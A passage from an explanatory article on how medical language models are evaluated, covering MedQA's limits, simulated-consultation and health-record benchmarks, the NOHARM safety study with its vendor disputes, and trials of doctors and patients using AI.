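The comparison may have been unfair to the clinical tools, because the team seems to have reused the tools' answers from 2025 while testing newer versions of the general models. The tools' MedQA scores are identical to those in the December 2025 preprint. But the general models of that time also scored higher than the tools on MedQA. In the preprint, Vishwanath and colleagues reported 96.2% for GPT-5, 94.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Sonnet's lead over OpenEvidence was not statistically significant.

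Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes the dispute that followed. The journal's peer reviewers had objected that general models might have learned the benchmark answers in training, so the team added the doctors' questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and its disclosures. The preprint's disclosures include consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

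The doctors' questions avoid most of the contamination problem, but not every source of bias. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that general models had an advantage because they write more fluently. The doctors had also chosen to ask a GPT system, so their questions may be the kind that such systems answer well. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

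Medical training can still help smaller models. In Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, the medically trained Baichuan-M2 outperformed GLM-4.5 Air, a much larger general model.

### Removing the correct answer

A model can know a lot of medicine and still depend on the format of the exam. One way to test this is to change the answer options but not the case. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 MedQA questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician agreed that the new option was correct.

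A model that works through the case should reject the three remaining options and choose the new one, while a model that looks for the most familiar match between case and option will tend to choose a wrong one.

All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, or six questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini lost about 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B lost more. Llama's score fell the most, from about 81% to 43%.

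Part of the drop may come from the new "none" option. On the gout question, removing hydrochlorothiazide leaves amlodipine, losartan and lisinopril. The question asks which drug "most likely" contributed, and some studies have linked lisinopril's class of drugs to a slightly higher risk of gout. A model that chose lisinopril would lose the point even though that answer has some support. The clinician's review should have removed the worst cases of this kind. The format was also unfamiliar to the models, because few MedQA questions have a "none" option.

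DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the least, and they were the only two of the six models trained to reason before answering, like OpenAI's o1-preview. This supports the reply that newer models depend less on familiar patterns. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may lose even less. But even DeepSeek-R1's drop was larger than the gap between Med-Gemini and o1-preview. The size of each drop is also uncertain, because the test had only 68 questions.

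### Exam questions and real patient notes

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people take it to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues asked whether MedQA has it. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA.

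They compared MedQA with records from a large academic medical center. For each question, they took the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, and found 10 doctors' notes that mentioned it in the section on assessment and plan. They then tested whether models that answered the exam question correctly also made the right decision in those 10 cases. They call this measure α:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question)

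If MedQA predicted clinical performance perfectly, α would be close to 1. It was between 0.29 and 0.56:

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 0.29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 0.49 |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 0.48 |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 0.56 |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 0.38 |

Llama 3 ranked second to last on MedQA but first on the real cases. GPT-4 ranked second on MedQA but second to last on the real cases, partly because it often gave no answer. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but across these seven models it is about −0.06, which is practically zero. Within each model, a correct exam answer was a slightly better predictor of success on the matching cases. Models were more likely to get those cases right when they had answered the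 exam question correctly, by between 1 percentage point for GPT-4 and 14 for Orpomed.

One likely reason for the lower scores is that patient notes don't come with answer options. When Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options in MedQA questions, every model did worse as the number rose. Flan-PaLM's lower score on the five-option version fits this pattern.

Alaa and colleagues also sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation, and found that MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The real notes contained many more medical concepts per patient. The gout question mentions one new medicine and one joint. A real note on the same man might list eight medicines, an old knee injury and a page of normal blood results, and the model would have to work out which of these mattered.

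The matching method was crude, as Alaa and colleagues partly acknowledge. The answer to the gout question is hydrochlorothiazide, so their method would select notes with that drug in the plan. Most of those patients would be taking it for high blood pressure, and their cases would not test whether a model knows that the drug can cause gout. Such mismatches could explain some of the gap between exam and clinic. The models were also weak by later standards, with none above 75% on MedQA, so we can't infer from these results how a model scoring 96% would do on the same notes.

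Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run this kind of check themselves. Each hospital would compare public benchmarks with its own records and publish only the results, so no patient data would have to leave the hospital. Researchers could then choose the benchmarks that best predicted performance on real cases.

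## How are medical models tested on clinical work, and how do they do?

A MedQA question gives a model every fact it needs and a short list of possible answers. Newer tests remove one or both of these aids. Some use simulated patients, others use real patients' records, and a few studies have measured what happens when doctors or patients use the models.

### AgentClinic: MedQA cases as consultations

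*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA questions into simulated consultations between language models. The model under test plays the doctor and starts with little more than an instruction to diagnose the patient. Another model plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history. A third has the examination and lab results and provides them only on request. The doctor has 20 turns to ask questions and order tests, then must name a diagnosis without answer options. A moderator model compares that diagnosis with the correct one.

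A MedQA question about gout includes the finding that the joint fluid contains crystals, which a doctor would learn only by ordering an analysis of the fluid.

Schmidgall and colleagues also built cases from hospital records. The accuracy of the seven models was:

| Model playing the doctor | Cases from MedQA | Cases from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
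| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

MedQA scores predicted these results only weakly. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by 5.5 points on MedQA, but it scored 17 points lower as a doctor in AgentClinic. Some of the drop from MedQA must come from the missing answer options, but gathering information clearly mattered too. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the turns from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%.

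The score also depends on which model plays the patient. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases when GPT-4 also played the patient and 46% when Mixtral did, perhaps because GPT-4 gave more detailed replies as the patient. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

### HealthBench: written answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations that end with a message from a patient or a clinician. The model writes the next reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI created the conversations partly with AI and partly by asking people to look for weaknesses in models. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, 48,562 in all, and gave each one a number of points, which is negative for things a reply should not do. The score for a reply is:

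score = points for the criteria it meets / maximum possible points

If the man with the painful toe wrote to a chatbot, its reply might earn points for asking about new medicines and lose points for telling him to stop his blood pressure tablets without seeing a doctor.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. In OpenAI's own check, it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

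o1 scored about 96% on MedQA, but OpenAI gives its HealthBench score as 41.8%, compared with 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for the later o3. On a subset of difficult conversations, o1 scored only 7.9%. This does not mean that most of its advice was wrong, because a reply also loses points for whatever it leaves out. On a subset with criteria that at least two physicians had validated, all seven models that OpenAI listed scored between 82.6% and 92.8%.

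Scores have risen since then. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 on the 500 HealthBench tasks that Vishwanath and colleagues used, although their sample and grading may not match OpenAI's.

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. Physicians writing their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

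OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it, and it's hard to tell which way that biased the results. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. It chose conversations that were hard for its own recent models, which should have lowered their scores relative to rivals. On the other hand, in Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026), Peter Bonis says that AI graders of the kind used in HealthBench "tend to reward family resemblance". Bonis is chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, which sells a competing tool.

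### MedAgentBench: work in a health-record system

Doctors spend much of their day looking things up in patient records and entering orders. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a record system using de-identified data from 100 real patients. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for it. The system uses FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data, so a model that can work in the simulation could in principle also work in a hospital's system.

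One type of task asks the model to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low:

1. The model requests the patient's potassium results and finds the latest one, for example 3.2.
2. The instructions set a threshold of 3.5 and a dose of 10 units for every 0.1 below it, so the model calculates a dose of 30 units.
3. The model writes an order with the correct drug code, dose and patient number, in the format that the system requires.

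The model gets one attempt and at most eight rounds of requests. A program then checks the answer or the order. The prompt supplies the drug codes and the dosing rule, so this task requires careful work more than medical knowledge.

| Model | All tasks | Looking up information | Taking action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.7% | 70.7% | 54.7% |
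| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| o3-mini | 51.7% | 54.7% | 48.7% |

The best model completed 209 of the 300 tasks, but only about half of those that involved recording data or placing an order. Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, was much better at taking action than at finding information. Results may be uneven partly because the 300 tasks come from only ten templates, as *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out. A model that misunderstands the format of one template could lose ten percentage points.

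Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still gives 69.7% as the best result, but that result dates from early 2025, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of the test with a better prompt, tools for arithmetic and formatting, and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. The designers evidently thought that many failures had little to do with medicine. Because the test has only ten templates, a memory of past failures should also make the remaining tasks much easier.

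### NOHARM: how much harm could the advice do?

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) took 100 cases across ten specialties from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients, then made ten variants of each case by altering details that should not affect the advice. The expanded version of July 2026 therefore has 1,100 items but only 100 separate cases, although *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) describes them as 1,100 real cases.

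The model writes a plan for each patient. Three physicians had already rated a long list of possible actions for each case, 4,249 across all cases, from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). The model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

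Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate. Recall, *R*, is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. The overall score is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. All the models did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details affected their advice.

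The clinical tools did better than the general models, the reverse of what Vishwanath and colleagues had found. Palmer gives severe error rates of 2.9% to 5.4% for the four clinical tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The results may differ because doctors at NYU had mostly asked short questions, while NOHARM rewards complete plans. Prompting for completeness raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores, perhaps because the clinical tools' makers had already instructed them to be thorough. But the clinical tools did better with every prompt Wu and colleagues tried.

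These error rates don't measure harm to patients. The AI grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. A doctor reading the plan might have taken that action anyway.

### The vendors' dispute

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the four clinical tools, from AMBOSS, Doximity, Glass Health and OpenEvidence, but two of the companies advertised their rank. Mullie (2026) promoted Doximity's result on the company's blog in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS claimed first place, with an F1 score of 86.15% and the lowest rate of severe errors, 2.9%. AMBOSS is also one of the exam-preparation sites that supplied MedQA's questions.

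OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, contested Doximity's score. He told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for a repeat test, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the work. Wu and colleagues had published 30% of the cases in June, before they tested some of the systems. To see how having already seen the cases would affect scores, they gave one model the published cases and their answers, and trained another on them. Both got nearly perfect scores on the published cases but not on the others, and none of the systems in the study showed this pattern.

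That check does not fully answer Nadler. The researchers had earlier typed all 100 base cases into several products by hand, so a company that kept those questions could have improved its results on both the published and unpublished cases. Nadler gives no evidence in the quoted remarks that any company did this.

OpenEvidence advertised a different result from the same paper. Palmer reports that when physicians could use any tool they liked, OpenEvidence was their most popular AI tool and nobody chose Doximity. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence later reported that its Darwin model beat Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on both NOHARM and HealthBench Professional. By October, Doximity's post, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, was credited to Phull (2026) and no longer mentioned OpenEvidence.

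### o1 on emergency cases

In a 2026 *Science* study, Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1 on written cases and then on real ones. According to Stanford HAI's summary, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 78% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and put it first for 52%. On five patient-management cases, its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources.

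The most realistic part used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department. o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) gave diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Experts rated the diagnoses without knowing which came from o1. They judged o1's diagnosis exactly right or very close in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the stage, and it did better than both physicians at every stage.

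With 76 cases, the 95% margin of error on each percentage is about ten points, so the size of o1's lead is uncertain. But the cases came from ordinary hospital records that nobody had edited into exam questions, so the model that set the MedQA record also did well on real patients' records, at least at diagnosis. The test did not require it to examine patients, decide what to ask them or deal with the consequences of a wrong treatment.

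### Doctors with a model

Giving physicians a strong model does not necessarily improve their diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Graders gave points for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. Although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, the physicians' median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

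The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4, while the physicians had to work out how to use it themselves. Training physicians to use the model might therefore close some of the gap. The physicians may also have trusted their own first idea over the model's.

The NOHARM team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and 101 physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they wanted. This time AI improved their scores, but physicians using it still did worse than leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the physicians evidently knew things that were missing from the model's answers.

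### Members of the public with a model

Patients have a harder job than doctors, because they may not know which symptoms matter. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify a possible condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

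Bean and colleagues gave the descriptions directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for deciding what to do. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time.

In the conversations, participants left out important details, and the models sometimes misunderstood what participants told them. Participants' final answers also omitted some correct conditions that the models had named, much as the physicians in the NOHARM experiment ignored good advice.

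Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. This finding is a problem for AgentClinic as well as MedQA, because a language model playing a patient tends to describe its symptoms more clearly than a worried person does. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Many researchers pointed Palmer to a project by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, as a strong example of research on outcomes in real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the project's tool, AI Consult, which ran in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record and alerted them when it detected a possible mistake. Clinicians could ignore the alerts.

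The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with some clinicians randomly assigned to have AI Consult. The main outcome was the number of clinical errors, which independent physicians identified by reading the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

This study is stronger evidence than any benchmark score because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their normal work. But it measured errors in written records, and patients' own reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested its own model. The tool's design may have mattered as much as the model's knowledge, since clinicians did not have to think of a question or write a prompt.

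### The AI Index 2026

Stanford HAI reported new MedQA records in the 2024 and 2025 editions of its AI Index, but the medicine chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on MedQA. It features MedAgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents, and Brodeur and colleagues' results on clinical reasoning.

Stanford HAI concludes that "strong benchmark results have yet to translate reliably to measurable clinical outcomes". It cites a review by ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard network behind NOHARM, of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

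The AI tools with measured benefits mostly do narrower jobs. Some write notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and several hospital systems reported that this saved their doctors time. Others look for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. UC San Diego Health reported that deaths from sepsis fell by 17%, or 1.9 percentage points, across 6,217 admissions with its system, COMPOSER. COMPOSER monitors more than 150 measurements for each patient and does not answer medical questions, so a test like MedQA could not have predicted its success.
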